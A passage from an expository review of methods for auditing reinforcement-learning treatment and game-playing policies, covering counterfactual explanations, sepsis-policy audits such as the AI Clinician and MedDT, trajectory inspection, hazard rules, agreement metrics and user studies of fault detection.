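Practice does not explain the improvement, because the group with real frames had the same practice and the same tally. But the two methods also chose the alternative action differently, which may explain some of the gap. The task was easier than a real review, since participants knew that one agent was faulty and had only four possible faults to choose from.

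### Feeding the changed image back to the agent

A changed situation counts as a counterfactual only if the policy acts differently in it. In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) checked this for the earlier method by giving its images to the same Space Invaders agents. The normal agent took the intended action 18% of the time and the faulty one 17%. The game has six actions, so an agent choosing at random would have taken the intended action about as often.

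Participants had therefore found the fault using pictures that were mostly not counterfactuals. Huber and colleagues suggest that the earlier method is good at leaving unchanged whatever the agent ignores, which is enough to reveal a blind spot but would not be enough to show how an object has to change before the agent acts differently. The check was somewhat harsh, because the agents normally receive four successive frames but were given four copies of a single frame. Under the same conditions, however, the new method produced the intended action 70% and 53% of the time.

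GANterfactual-RL uses a technique from software that turns a photo of a horse into one of a zebra without altering the background. It sorts recorded game images by the action the agent chose, then trains a network to alter an image from one group so that it looks like it belongs to another. Training penalizes images that look unrealistic, images that a classifier does not assign to the intended action, and changes that the network cannot reverse.

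The researchers tested GANterfactual-RL with three Pac-Man agents. One was rewarded with the ordinary game score, in which eating blue ghosts earns the most, one for eating power pills, and one for staying alive. Participants saw five situations for each agent and named the objects that mattered most to its strategy. They averaged 0.8 out of three points without explanations, 1.18 with the earlier method and 1.65 with GANterfactual-RL. The improvement over no explanation was significant, but the researchers removed seven of the 30 people in the GANterfactual-RL group and none in the group without explanations. Some could be removed for never looking at the counterfactuals, which was possible only in the groups that had them, so those groups may have ended up with more careful participants.

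Neither kind of explanation helped people choose the right agent for a high score or for long survival. Huber and colleagues point out that choosing well also requires knowledge of the game. People often assume that the agent that survives longest will score the most, but an aggressive agent can score higher by eating blue ghosts.

The RACCER study had a similar result. Its 121 participants learned about two agents that had to shoot a dragon on a small grid. One agent went round walls to save costs, and the other chopped through them to save time. People who saw RACCER's explanations correctly predicted 76.19% of the agents' actions in new situations, compared with 70.94% for people who saw GANterfactual-RL's explanations (p = 0.02). The study had no group without explanations, so it is unclear how much either method helped. When asked which agent to use for low cost or for speed, the groups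 were right 53% and 59% of the time, not much better than chance.

In both studies, people learned more about what the agents responded to but did not get better at judging which agent suited a goal. Clinicians might do better, because they know what a treatment is for. But according to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), researchers have so far applied counterfactual methods for reinforcement learning only in simple settings such as grid worlds and Atari games.

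### Three tests of a sepsis policy

A sweep requires only the policy, a set of recorded patients and an expectation to test, with no image generator. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (Ren and Liao, 2026) groups three such tests under the name Counterfactual Clinical Audit and applies them to two policies trained on the same hospital database as the AI Clinician. Both policies set doses of fluid and vasopressor based on measurements from six successive four-hour steps.

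One policy, MedDT, learns to predict the doses that clinicians gave from inputs that include the patient's earlier doses and the reward still to come. The other, HCT-RL, does not receive the earlier doses. It combines imitation with an estimate of future reward, and training keeps that estimate low for doses that do not appear in the records.

MedDT looked better than HCT-RL on the usual measures. Its mean squared error in reproducing the clinicians' doses was 0.0098, compared with 0.0742, and its off-policy estimate was slightly higher, at 65.29 compared with 63.43.

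One test checks whether the policy reacts to something it should ignore. Ren and Liao add random noise to creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function, and keep everything else the same. The sensitivity S is the average change in the recommended doses:

S = average over patients of ‖π(s) − π(s with noisy creatinine)‖

The double bars stand for the size of the change in the two doses taken together. A policy that ignores creatinine scores 0.

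Another test concerns lactate. The researchers set it to the same value ℓ at all six steps and repeat this for 15 values, from two standard deviations below the average to five above. For each value they calculate the average intensity of treatment:

A(ℓ) = average over patients of √(fluid dose² + vasopressor dose²)

They then calculate the rank correlation ρ between lactate and treatment intensity. ρ is +1 if intensity rises with every increase in lactate and −1 if it falls with every increase. Ren and Liao expect a positive value because the guidelines they cite recommend using lactate to guide resuscitation.

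The remaining test asks whether the policy responds more urgently when several signs get worse together. The researchers lower blood pressure in ten steps, once on its own and once with heart rate and lactate rising at the same time. They fit a straight line to the average vasopressor dose in each case and compare the slopes:

Δ = |slope when all three change| − |slope when only pressure changes|

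A positive Δ is meant to show that the dose rises faster when the other signs also worsen. But the formula leaves out the sign of each slope, so a policy that cut the dose faster as the patient deteriorated would also have a positive Δ. A reviewer should therefore look at the curves as well.

| | MedDT | HCT-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Error in reproducing clinicians' doses | 0.0098 | 0.0742 |
| Sensitivity to creatinine noise (S) | 0.060 | 0.032 |
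| Treatment as lactate rises | falls by about 15%, then partly recovers | rises by about 10% |
| Rank correlation with lactate (ρ) | −0.67 | +1.00 |
| Extra urgency when other signs worsen (Δ) | about 0 | positive |

A team that chose between these policies by imitation error or estimated value would have picked the one that treats less as lactate rises. On newer records from the same hospital, MedDT's vasopressor doses were lower when heart rate and lactate also worsened than when only blood pressure fell. Ren and Liao did not repeat the lactate test on those records. They report the test for only one of the five training runs of each policy, so it is unclear how often training produces this fault.

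### Treatment withdrawn at the end of life

Ren and Liao attribute MedDT's response to cases of end-of-life care in the training data. When a patient is dying despite treatment, the family and the doctors may decide to stop seeking a cure and focus on comfort. Doctors then reduce or stop the vasopressor, often while lactate is very high. If the data omit this decision, the doctors appear to have responded to rising lactate by treating less. A policy that imitates them can learn this as a rule, which Ren and Liao call toxic mimicry. They consider MedDT especially vulnerable because it receives the earlier doses as input and can continue a downward trend in them.

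Decisions of this kind are common. In *Withholding or withdrawing invasive interventions may not accelerate time to death*, Ramazzotti, Clardy and colleagues (2019) studied 6,436 admissions from the same database, all of patients who died within 30 days of entering intensive care. Fewer than 1% died after a failed attempt at resuscitation. The researchers infer that the vast majority died because doctors had ended curative treatment.

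The developers of the AI Clinician had foreseen the problem and excluded patients who had received vasopressors, were no longer receiving them when the recorded period ended, and died within 24 hours of that point. Ren and Liao say they prepared their data the same way but do not mention this exclusion. If they applied it, the clearest cases of withdrawal had already been removed, and their explanation has to depend on less obvious ones, such as patients whose doses doctors reduced gradually.

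The explanation is plausible, but Ren and Liao did not test it. The records contain partial labels for the goal of care, although Ren and Liao describe them as having none. Ramazzotti and colleagues used do-not-resuscitate status from the older database. *Code Status Transitions of Patients with Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* (Su, Hsiao and colleagues, 2025) found dated orders in the newer one. Of 567 patients with this type of brain haemorrhage who began with no limits on their care, 146 later had an order against resuscitation or intubation.

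Researchers could remove everything recorded after such an order, retrain MedDT and repeat the lactate test. If the correlation became positive, that would support the explanation. The labels are imperfect because a patient with a do-not-resuscitate order may still receive vasopressors, and 28 of the 146 patients later returned to full treatment. An order for comfort measures only would be a better marker. *Examining the Role of Race in End-of-Life Care* reports that the hospital's ordering system has such a category, but researchers would need access to it.

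Confounding by severity is a rival explanation. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) describes how this confounding leads policies to undertreat when their states mix very sick patients with less sick ones. MedDT mainly imitates, but future reward is one of its inputs, so it could also learn to associate survival with light treatment. Comparing MedDT with HCT-RL can't show which explanation is right, because the two policies differ in several ways. Retraining MedDT with only the earlier doses removed would show how much those doses contribute.

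### Patients who do not exist

When a patient's lactate climbs to five standard deviations above average, other measurements change too. The records contain few or no patients whose lactate rose that far while everything else stayed the same, so the policy's response to such a case is largely extrapolation. This may explain MedDT's partial recovery at the highest values.

The altered records are especially misleading for MedDT. If a real patient had normal lactate and received little treatment, MedDT's altered inputs describe someone who had extremely high lactate for a whole day and whose doctors did almost nothing. In real records, many such patients would be dying, and their doctors would have stopped trying to cure them. The test may therefore trigger the end-of-life pattern in patients it does not apply to, and overstate how often MedDT would undertreat an ordinary patient. HCT-RL does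 not receive the earlier doses, so its inputs do not contain this contradiction. A fairer sweep would stay within the range of lactate seen in similar patients, change related measurements together, and report how many recorded patients resemble each altered one.

Combining the two treatments into one intensity measure can also hide a shift from one to the other. Suppose a policy gives 3 units of fluid and 1 of vasopressor at low lactate, and 1 of fluid and 2.5 of vasopressor at high lactate. The intensity falls by 15%, from 3.16 to 2.69, although the vasopressor dose has more than doubled. Ren and Liao describe MedDT as reducing vasopressors, but this measure cannot distinguish a reduction from a shift between treatments. The AI Clinician recommends such a shift, which may not be an error. Plotting the two doses separately would show whether each rose or fell.

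Ren and Liao's decision to treat creatinine as irrelevant to these doses is also open to dispute, because a doctor might reasonably give less fluid to a patient whose kidneys cannot remove the excess. A policy that responds to creatinine could be making the same adjustment. Low sensitivity does not prove that a policy chooses doses well either, since one that gave every patient the same dose would score a perfect 0. A variable with no medical meaning, such as the patient's record number, would make a clearer test.

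The expected direction for lactate is uncertain too. Ren and Liao say the guidelines recommend using lactate to guide resuscitation and adjusting vasopressors to reach a target blood pressure. If lactate rises while blood pressure stays the same, it is not clear that the vasopressor dose should rise. The guidelines could also be wrong for some patients, and a policy that improved on them would fail the test. A failure is therefore a good reason to investigate a policy, but not enough reason to reject it.

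A computer calculated the audit's scores without clinician reviewers, and nobody measured whether clinicians would notice the fault in MedDT's curve or agree that it was a fault. Researchers could test this by asking clinicians what doses they would give at several lactate levels before showing them the policy's doses. *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (Li, Albert-Smet and Faisal, 2020) describes an interface that could be adapted for this. Three intensive-care consultants used it to read the histories of ten patients and enter the doses they would give, each with a margin of uncertainty. Repeating the procedure with altered histories would produce a range of expert responses to compare with the policy's curve.

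### The policy's action and the patient's outcome

Searches and sweeps support statements about the policy, such as "with a lactate of 2 instead of 6, it would have given less vasopressor." Anyone who has the program can check this by running it. The test changes only the lactate value given to the policy, not the patient's condition, so it cannot show whether the patient would have fared better with less vasopressor.

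*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a separate group of methods that change an agent's actions and compare what happens next. In a game, a program can return to the same moment and try a different action. For a patient, the program has to simulate the course of the illness, and a simulator learned from hospital records can reproduce the confounding in those records.

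A clinician who sees "the policy would stop the vasopressor if lactate were below 2" on a display may take it as advice to lower lactate, or as evidence that patients below 2 do not need the drug. The display supports neither conclusion. Ren and Liao acknowledge that passing the audit does not show that patients would benefit. The lactate test checks only the order of the doses, so a policy that gave every patient twice the safe amount could still have a correlation of +1.

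## Flagging departures from standard practice and following them through

Reviewers can also start with the states where a policy departs furthest from standard practice, and examine what a model predicts will happen to the patient next. Ji and colleagues call this trajectory inspection. They tried it on their own replication of the AI Clinician, built with the original code from 20,090 intensive-care admissions. The method requires a model of how patients move from one state to another, which the AI Clinician includes.

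### The procedure

1. Find states where the policy recommends something rare and more aggressive than usual. Ji and colleagues looked for recommended actions that doctors had taken at most 1% of the time in that state, which gave them 15 states. For the ten rarest, they compared the recommended doses with the most common ones.
2. Find patients for whom the model predicts a surprisingly good outcome. The program simulates five roll-outs from a patient's first recorded state, averages their rewards and subtracts the reward the patient actually had. It then averages this difference over all the patients who began in the same state.
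3. Simulate the course. At each four-hour step, the program takes the policy's action and draws the next state at random, using the frequencies in the records. A roll-out ends in 90-day survival, in death or after 20 steps.
4. Read the roll-outs beside the patient's actual measurements, treatments and clinical notes, and write down whatever looks implausible.
5. Turn each oddity into a question about the whole dataset.

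The clinical notes are valuable because the policy never received them, so they can reveal a diagnosis, an operation or a decision to stop treatment that its variables leave out. The last step also addresses the objection that a single case proves nothing, since one patient's case only has to raise a question, which can then be investigated using the rest of the records.

Some of the surprising outcomes will be bad luck. Suppose the model correctly gives a group of patients an 80% chance of survival. One in five will die, and all five roll-outs for a patient will end in survival about a third of the time, so even a perfect model would produce some large gaps. Averaging over patients with the same starting state helps only if there are many of them.

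### A patient recovering from heart surgery

For the search on aggressive treatment, Ji and colleagues chose a state in which most measurements were normal but the white-cell count was slightly raised. This state occurs 632 times in the training data.

| | Fluid over four hours | Vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) | Times doctors chose it | Patients who survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common treatment | 30 ml | None | 161 | 148 (92%) |
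| Policy's recommendation | 848 ml | 0.13 | 6 | 6 (100%) |

The most common treatment is close to no treatment, since 30 ml is about enough to keep a drip line open.

One of the patients in this state had just had coronary bypass surgery. Doctors had given her fluids and vasopressors soon after the operation, but by 20 hours into her stay they had greatly reduced or stopped both. A scan had shown signs of fluid in her lungs, and doctors later gave her drugs to remove the excess. She went home five days after the operation. The policy would have restarted both treatments at higher doses, which Ji and colleagues think would probably have increased the risk of fluid in her lungs.

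The roll-outs were odd too. In two of the five, she left intensive care within four hours of receiving the vasopressor, and in most she was still on it when she left. Doctors would normally wean a patient off the drug and watch her before letting her leave. Her simulated blood pressure also barely changed at the step after the dose, although her real pressure had risen promptly when she received the drug earlier.

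### What six survivors can show

The policy prefers the rare treatment because all six patients who received it survived. A 95% confidence interval shows how little this means. Its lower limit is the survival rate p at which six survivors out of six would occur only 2.5% of the time:

p⁶ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.54

The result is therefore compatible with a true survival rate anywhere from about 54% to 100%, so nearly half of the patients given this treatment could be dying. If survival were 92%, as with the usual treatment, all six patients would still survive about 60% of the time. Doctors would have to see about 44 survivors in a row before the lower limit passed 92%, whereas the AI Clinician's minimum for keeping an action was five cases.

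The policy also chooses the action that looks best from a list, which makes such accidents more likely. Suppose doctors have tried ten rare treatments on six patients each, and each treatment has a true survival rate of 80%. There is a 95% chance that at least one treatment will have all six patients survive, and a policy that ignores sample size will prefer it to a usual treatment with 92% survival.

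The six patients may also have differed from the other patients in the same state. Jeter and colleagues describe how this can happen when records are grouped into four-hour steps. Within one step, a patient's blood pressure can plummet, then recover after a doctor gives a vasopressor. The summary of that step may show a normal pressure and a vasopressor, as if the doctor had treated a patient who did not need it. With only six patients, a reviewer could read all the records and find out why they received the drug.

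### A patient with lung cancer

The search for surprisingly good outcomes flagged a man who had died, although all five of his roll-outs ended in 90-day survival. He had collapsed, and doctors found fluid around his right lung and a large mass inside it. A chest tube drained more than a litre, his condition improved quickly, and doctors began to reduce his vasopressor after 44 hours. But the mass was stage IIIA lung cancer. He, his family and his doctors eventually decided against further aggressive treatment, and he died soon afterwards.

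In the roll-outs, the patient survived on small amounts of fluid and vasopressor. Ji and colleagues consider this implausible because no dose of either could treat his tumour. Two of the roll-outs also ended after four hours and another after 12, whereas the average intensive-care stay lasts 3.3 days.

The recommended doses may have been reasonable for this patient, so the case mainly casts doubt on the model's prediction. That still matters because the policy chooses actions by their predicted outcomes. The model also lacked a score for the patient's other illnesses. The AI Clinician's published description lists this score among its variables, but the public code that Ji and colleagues followed leaves it out. The goal of care also changed from survival to comfort, which a reward based only on survival cannot represent.

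### Checking the whole dataset

Ji and colleagues first asked why so many roll-outs ended early. They simulated patients under the doctors' own treatment, so that any mismatch with the records would come from the model rather than the policy. Short stays were still more common in the simulation than in the records.

The cause was how the records were cut off. They cover at most 20 steps, and many patients were still in intensive care when their records ended. The data preparation nevertheless adds a final move to "survived" or "died", based on the patient's condition at 90 days. Because a state does not include the step number, the model cannot restrict these artificial endings to step 20 and spreads them over all steps.

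For example, suppose 100 patients all stay for 20 steps. The data then contain 2,000 steps and 100 endings, so a model with only one state would give every step a 5% chance of ending the stay. Its simulated patients would stay for 20 steps on average, like the real ones, but 62% would leave before step 20, including 5% who would leave right after the first step.

Komorowski and colleagues had missed this mismatch in an earlier check because they compared averages. In their reply to Jeter and colleagues, they simulated 2.5 million patients and found an average stay of 14.51 steps, compared with 14.42 in the data. Mortality also matched, at 22.47% and 22.5%. Ji and colleagues found the mismatch by comparing the full range of stay lengths.

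To check whether the surgical patient's vasopressor was an isolated case, they examined the 100 states in which doctors had most rarely chosen the recommended action. Doctors had chosen it 6.4 times per state on average, compared with 154.5 times for the most common action. The most common treatment included no vasopressor in 99 of these states, but the policy recommended one in 87. In 49, it recommended a large dose, defined as the upper half of the doses that doctors gave. These states account for 26.2% of the steps in the training data, so the problem affects more than a few unusual patients.

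The last question concerned patients who leave intensive care while still on a vasopressor.

| Stays ending in 90-day survival | Still on a vasopressor | Still on a large dose |
|---|---|---|
| Training records that end in discharge (8,271) | 4.9% | 2.6% |
| Training records cut off at the time limit (1,714) | 10.3% | 5.6% |
| Roll-outs under the policy | 52.8% | 31.2% |

The cut-off may explain some of this, because a patient who is still on the drug at step 20 and later recovers appears to have gone home on it. The four-hour steps may also contribute. Each step records the highest dose given, so a patient who stopped the drug early in the last step still counts as receiving it. But the policy also prescribes vasopressors more often than doctors do, which would raise the figure even if the model of discharge were accurate. Repeating the count for roll-outs under the doctors' treatment would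 help separate these causes.

### What the search can miss

Ji and colleagues discuss only two patients, and they had no list of known faults to check against. Their study therefore shows that trajectory inspection can uncover serious errors, but not what share of the errors it finds. They also did not train a corrected policy.

The search for rare actions targets only treatment that is too aggressive. It would miss a policy that withholds vasopressors from patients in shock, and it might also miss the imitating policy that reduced treatment as lactate rose. Reviewers could easily add a search for states where the policy recommends much less treatment than doctors usually give. Neither search would find a harmful action that is also common practice.

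The roll-outs have another weakness because they come from a model of the same records. If severity is missing from the records, a harmful treatment can lead to a believable recovery in the simulation, and the reviewer will see nothing odd.

### Hazard rules written by experts

Experts can write down particular dangers in advance and have a computer check every decision for them, instead of looking for whatever seems strange. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), including several of the AI Clinician's original developers, did this for that system in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. They defined four hazards, covering too little and too much of each drug. In the table, "pressure" refers to mean arterial pressure, and "venous pressure" is the pressure in the large veins near the heart, a rough guide to how much fluid is in the patient's body.

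| Hazard | Decisions where it could arise | Times clinicians did it |
|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and almost no fluid, with pressure below 55 | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| Highest vasopressor dose, with pressure above 95 | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| No fluid, with pressure and venous pressure both low | 661 | 356 (54%) |
| Highest fluid dose, with normal pressure, high venous pressure and over 10 litres already accumulated | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

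Festor and colleagues report that, out of 984,269 decisions, clinicians made 21,489 hazardous ones and the AI Clinician made 20,079, about 7% fewer. (The clinicians' counts in the table add up to 1,000 more than their total, perhaps because some decisions involve two hazards.) The AI Clinician did better on three of the hazards, and the difference was not significant for withholding fluid.

They then subtracted 30 points from the reward whenever a decision in the training data met one of the hazard definitions, and retrained the policy. Because the penalty discourages hazardous decisions but doesn't forbid them, the new version still made 18,929 hazardous recommendations, 12% fewer than the clinicians. It recommended low doses of vasopressor more often, possibly to correct low blood pressure that the first version had left untreated.

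Festor and colleagues conclude that the retraining improved safety with little loss of performance, because the estimated value fell only from 99.5 to 90, while the clinicians' policy scored 0. These estimates are hard to believe, so they are weak evidence of how much the penalty reduced performance. On the AI Clinician's original scale, from −100 to 100, a value of 99.5 would mean that almost every patient survived, and a value of 0 would mean that half of the clinicians' patients died.

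The hazard counts also need careful interpretation, because clinicians who leave very low pressure untreated in more than half of cases may often have a reason. Festor and colleagues found that clinicians left it untreated more often in patients with milder organ failure and lower lactate, and suggest that doctors tolerated a low reading in people who were otherwise fairly well. Some patients receiving end-of-life care probably remained in the data. Others may have needed unusually high pressure, for example after a brain haemorrhage. A policy with a lower hazard count than the clinicians may therefore be avoiding their mistakes, or treating patients they were right not to treat.

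Hazard rules also cover only the dangers their writers anticipated. At most 16% of the decisions involved a patient to whom any of the four rules could apply. The recommendation for the surgical patient would have passed all four. Her 848 ml over four hours is 212 ml an hour, below the limit of 240, and her vasopressor dose of 0.13 is far below the limit of 0.65. Inspecting her trajectory revealed a fault that no rule covered. But rules can be applied to nearly a million decisions, more than any clinician could read.

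Once a rule is part of the reward, satisfying it is weaker evidence of safety, because training has pushed the policy to satisfy that particular rule. A team could keep some hazards out of training and use them only for testing.

### The dispute over vasopressors

The states with rare vasopressor recommendations bear on an older objection from Jeter and colleagues that nothing in the AI Clinician's design stops it from giving vasopressors to patients with normal blood pressure. They consider this harmful by any accepted standard. They also noted that nearly two-thirds of the patients had never received a vasopressor, and inferred that these patients did not need the program's advice.

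Komorowski and colleagues replied that this treats doctors as the gold standard. Their policy gives a vasopressor to more patients than doctors do, mostly at low doses, and gives less fluid, because too much fluid can harm patients with sepsis. They cited a randomized trial in which earlier use of a vasopressor improved the control of shock. They also criticized the cohort in Jeter and colleagues' re-creation, 5,366 patients who had all received both drugs. Such a cohort leaves out the decision whether to start a treatment, which is one of the hardest in medicine.

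The reply is right that going untreated does not prove that a patient needed no treatment. But the trial it cites enrolled patients in septic shock, while the AI Clinician's advice also covers patients without shock. Giving low doses earlier may be a good general strategy, but this does not justify each recommendation that resembles it. In the 100 states Ji and colleagues examined, the records contain about six relevant patients per state, too few to support the policy's choice. Komorowski and colleagues accept that their first model could have learned some wrong decisions, and say it needs prospective testing before clinical use.

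### Agreement with clinicians as a score

Researchers often condense these departures into one number, the share of decisions on which the policy and the clinicians agree. This number is easy to calculate but hard to interpret. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (Wanjari, 2026) compares two sepsis policies. The standard policy agreed with clinicians in 68.7% of decisions and the new one in 64.2%, and Wanjari reads the higher figure as a sign that the standard policy merely imitates clinicians. In the last few steps of each record, however, the new policy agreed more often (86.4% versus 75.0%), and Wanjari treats this higher agreement as evidence of safety.

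So the same measure counts against one policy and in favour of the other. The claim that the new policy improves on clinicians rests on the policy's own Q-values, which would be just as favourable if they were wrong. The last steps of a record are also a poor source of good examples, because they include doctors withdrawing treatment from dying patients.

Restricting the comparison to survivors does not solve the problem. *medR* (2026) does this because agreement with successful treatment suggests safe and effective behaviour. But survivors are less ill on average, and many decisions about their treatment are easy, so a policy could match those decisions and still treat the sickest patients badly. A patient's survival also does not show that each treatment helped.

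A policy can agree with doctors on most single decisions and still rarely match a whole course of treatment. If a policy matches 65% of decisions, and the matches are independent, it will match all 13 steps of an average stay for only 0.4% of patients. Gottesman and colleagues tested a policy that always chooses the doctors' most common action in each state, which is as close to standard practice as a policy with one fixed action per state can get. On average, it matched the full treatment of only 167 out of 3,855 patients.

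Averaging doses can also mislead. A patient who received a litre more fluid than the policy advised, and later a litre less, counts as having received exactly what it advised. Komorowski and colleagues acknowledge that their original plots of mortality against the dose gap had this fault. Adding up the size of each gap, whatever its direction, avoids it.

Scores based on distance can also make agreement look high. Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026), in *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, use this one:

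agreement = 1 − average of (|clinician's dose − policy's dose| ÷ largest recorded dose)

If the largest recorded dose is 100, the clinician gives 10 and the policy gives nothing, agreement is still 90%.

Romero-Hernández and Camara trained two policies on records from 47,144 intensive-care stays. One aimed only to reduce pain, and the other to reduce both pain and deaths up to 30 days after discharge. Training kept both close to the clinicians' doses. Patients whose treatment agreed more with the pain-only policy died slightly more often (correlation 0.119), while those whose treatment agreed more with the other policy died less often (−0.316). They trace the difference to patients with many other illnesses, and conclude that rewarding survival may produce safer policies.

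That is plausible, and the study shows that two policies can both stay near standard practice yet differ in important ways. But patients with many illnesses die more often whatever doses they receive, so the correlations do not show that following either policy would change mortality. The U-shaped mortality curves, which looked the same for a random policy, had the same weakness.

Some newer studies try to correct for this. *DeepEN* (2025), on tube feeding in intensive care, still plots outcomes against the gap between policy and clinician, but adds a regression that adjusts for age, sex, weight and severity of organ failure. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) considers outcomes beyond mortality, such as early recovery and the amount of treatment. Both are improvements, but adjustment can account only for recorded severity.

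Rhee shows that results can depend heavily on whether the reward accounts for severity. Across 20 Korean stroke centres, the estimated gain from the learned policy was larger where doctors agreed with it less (correlation −0.495), which could suggest that those hospitals had the most to learn. The correlation nearly disappeared (−0.026) when the reward was adjusted for severity.

Disagreement is more useful for choosing what to review. Rhee also sorted the disagreements by type and found that 57% involved whether to add a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug. A reviewer can use that breakdown, but not an overall agreement rate, to tell which clinical question to examine first.

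### When a policy should depart from practice

A policy meant to improve on practice has to depart from it somewhere. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues built the AI Clinician because evidence suggested that the usual ways of giving fluids and vasopressors are not the best and probably harm some patients. In the hazard study, clinicians gave the highest dose of fluid in 37% of decisions about patients who already seemed to have far too much. Some of those decisions may have been justified, but a policy that accurately imitated clinicians would also repeat the ones that weren't, and would score well on agreement for doing so.

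The main argument for staying close to standard practice is that old records provide little evidence about treatments nobody tried. Gottesman and colleagues advise researchers to consider only actions with enough data and policies not too different from what physicians do. They suggest a more modest aim, a tool that helps clinicians "mimic the best doctors at their best moments." But staying close to practice only makes estimates of a policy's performance more reliable, without making the policy itself better.

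When a policy and a clinician disagree, either may be wrong. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) reports that research on learned treatment policies has usually taken departures from the policy as evidence of clinician error. It proposes using clinicians' overrides to correct the system instead. Overrides often contain information that the system lacks, but a system that learns from all of them will also learn the clinicians' habits.

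Whether the doctor or the system is more likely to be right may depend on the case. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) evaluated a system's advice on the records of 6,928 sepsis patients. The advice improved on the original doctors' decisions overall but did significantly worse in complex cases, where conflicting information or other illnesses make the choice harder. A reviewer who relied on the system's average performance to assume it was right would be wrong most often about the patients who are hardest to treat.

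Reviewers can better judge a departure by checking how many similar patients received the recommended treatment, whether the notes explain why others did not, and whether any trial supports it. The policy with 19 decision regions does well on the first check because it departs from practice only where many doctors had chosen each option. The surgical patient's recommendation is weak on all three, since it rests on six patients, her notes describe a good recovery with fluid in her lungs, and the trial of early vasopressors studied people in shock. A reviewer can reject it without settling whether patients in septic shock should receive vasopressors earlier, which needs further trials.

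## How often people find a known fault in laboratory studies

To measure how often people find a fault, researchers need to know the right answer in advance, and Ji and colleagues did not know it for the sepsis policy. Researchers can plant a fault in a policy, or train an agent for a goal they have chosen and ask people to identify the goal. Few have done either. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 74 papers on explaining reinforcement learning, only 16 of which included a user study of any kind.

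### What makes a test fair

The simplest measure is the hit rate, the share of faulty items that reviewers reject. A reviewer who rejects everything has a hit rate of 100%, so a fair test also includes sound items and reports the false-alarm rate, the share of sound items that reviewers reject.

A test of explanations also needs a group that works without them, since people may find the fault unaided. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) estimates how much explanations could improve on people's unaided decisions, and recommends running a pilot without explanations first. Most of the explanations could add little when people judged the sentiment of a text, but all three kinds improved people's decisions when they had to detect deception.

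If participants choose from a list, some will be right by luck. Suppose a share k of them know the answer and the rest guess evenly. Then

accuracy = k + (1 − k) × chance, so k = (accuracy − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

If people who don't know the answer guess evenly among four options, an accuracy of 40% means that only 20% knew it. People rarely guess evenly, so this correction is rough, but it allows comparisons between studies with lists of different lengths.

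Finally, it is easier to sense that something is wrong than to say what it is. In the Space Invaders study, more people picked out the faulty agent than could name its fault. A vague suspicion may be enough to hold back a policy, but repairing the policy requires knowing what is wrong with it.

### Identifying an agent's goal

Towers and colleagues trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents, each with a different reward:

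- Eat dots: 1 point for each dot.
- Eat energy pills and ghosts: 1 point for each pill, and 1 for each ghost eaten while it is blue.
- Survive: half a point for every time step alive.
- Lose a life: minus half a point for every time step alive.

One hundred crowd workers answered 16 questions each. In each question, they saw a moment from the game with an explanation of one agent's behaviour, and had to say which of the four goals the agent had. The explanation was one of four kinds: a video of the agent's play from a similar moment in training, a forecast of its rewards over the next 40 steps, a sentence describing its next action, or a saliency map for that action, similar to the importance maps in the Pong study.

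| Explanation | Correct answers | Share who knew, if the rest guessed | Answers given with confidence | Correct among those | Rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 53.0% | 37% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Reward forecast | 34.9% | 13% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Next action | 28.7% | 5% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | none | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

People clearly beat the 25% expected from guessing on every goal only when they saw the video. With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. Towers and colleagues suggest that a map is misleading when the features people consider important for a goal differ from those the network relies on. For instance, a highlighted ghost could be something to chase or to avoid.

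The agent trained to lose a life is the closest to a policy with a perverse objective. Participants gave roughly 100 answers based on its videos. They were correct in 45, said it was after pills and ghosts in 28, and said it was trying to survive in 21. An agent that runs at a ghost in order to die can look as if it is hunting, which may explain some of the mistakes.

The reward forecast did slightly better for this agent, at 50.5%, because only this agent's goal had negative rewards, so a minus sign was enough to identify it. Accuracy for the other three goals averaged about 30%.

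When people saw only the next action, they answered "survive" 144 times out of 400 and "lose a life" 86 times, although the two answers were correct equally often. Towers and colleagues suspect that people prefer to believe an agent has a sensible goal. The results for the perverse goal are probably optimistic, because the questionnaire listed it as one of four possibilities, whereas a reviewer of an ordinary policy would have to think of it unprompted.

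People's impressions of the explanations were a poor guide to how accurately they answered, which suggests that asking reviewers whether they understand a policy is a poor way to find out if they do. They rated the next-action sentence almost as highly as the video for understanding, though with it they did little better than guessing. They gave the reward forecast the lowest ratings, though it had the second-highest accuracy. Ratings of how easy it was to identify the goal followed the same pattern. Confidence in individual answers was informative only for the video, where 31% of "unconfident" answers and 60% of "very confident" ones were right. For the next-action sentence, 21% of "very confident" answers were right.

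Some of the low scores may be due to the survey. Several participants found the instructions or explanations confusing, the survey had no attention checks after the introduction, and the agents sometimes played badly even by their own goals. The survey also had no group without explanations. But the same people used all four kinds of explanation, so differences between participants cannot explain why the video did so much better than the rest.

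### Finding the cause of a failure

People did better when they had watched an agent fail and had to say why. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) trained agents to make coffee in a simulated world whose surroundings never changed during training. The recipes were strange (one ingredient was lava) so that participants could not rely on common sense. The researchers then moved, blocked or removed one object and recorded what went wrong.

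Their explanations came from a reverse world model, a network that reconstructs the previous situation from the current one and the action that led to it. Given the action the agent should have taken, the network generates an image of the surroundings in which the agent would have taken that action. A viewer can compare this image with the real scene.

All 70 participants saw a video of each failure and four snapshots from it, and 37 of them also saw a generated picture beside each snapshot. All participants identified the cause by choosing one of four objects and one of four things that might have happened to it, so a random guess would be right one time in 16.

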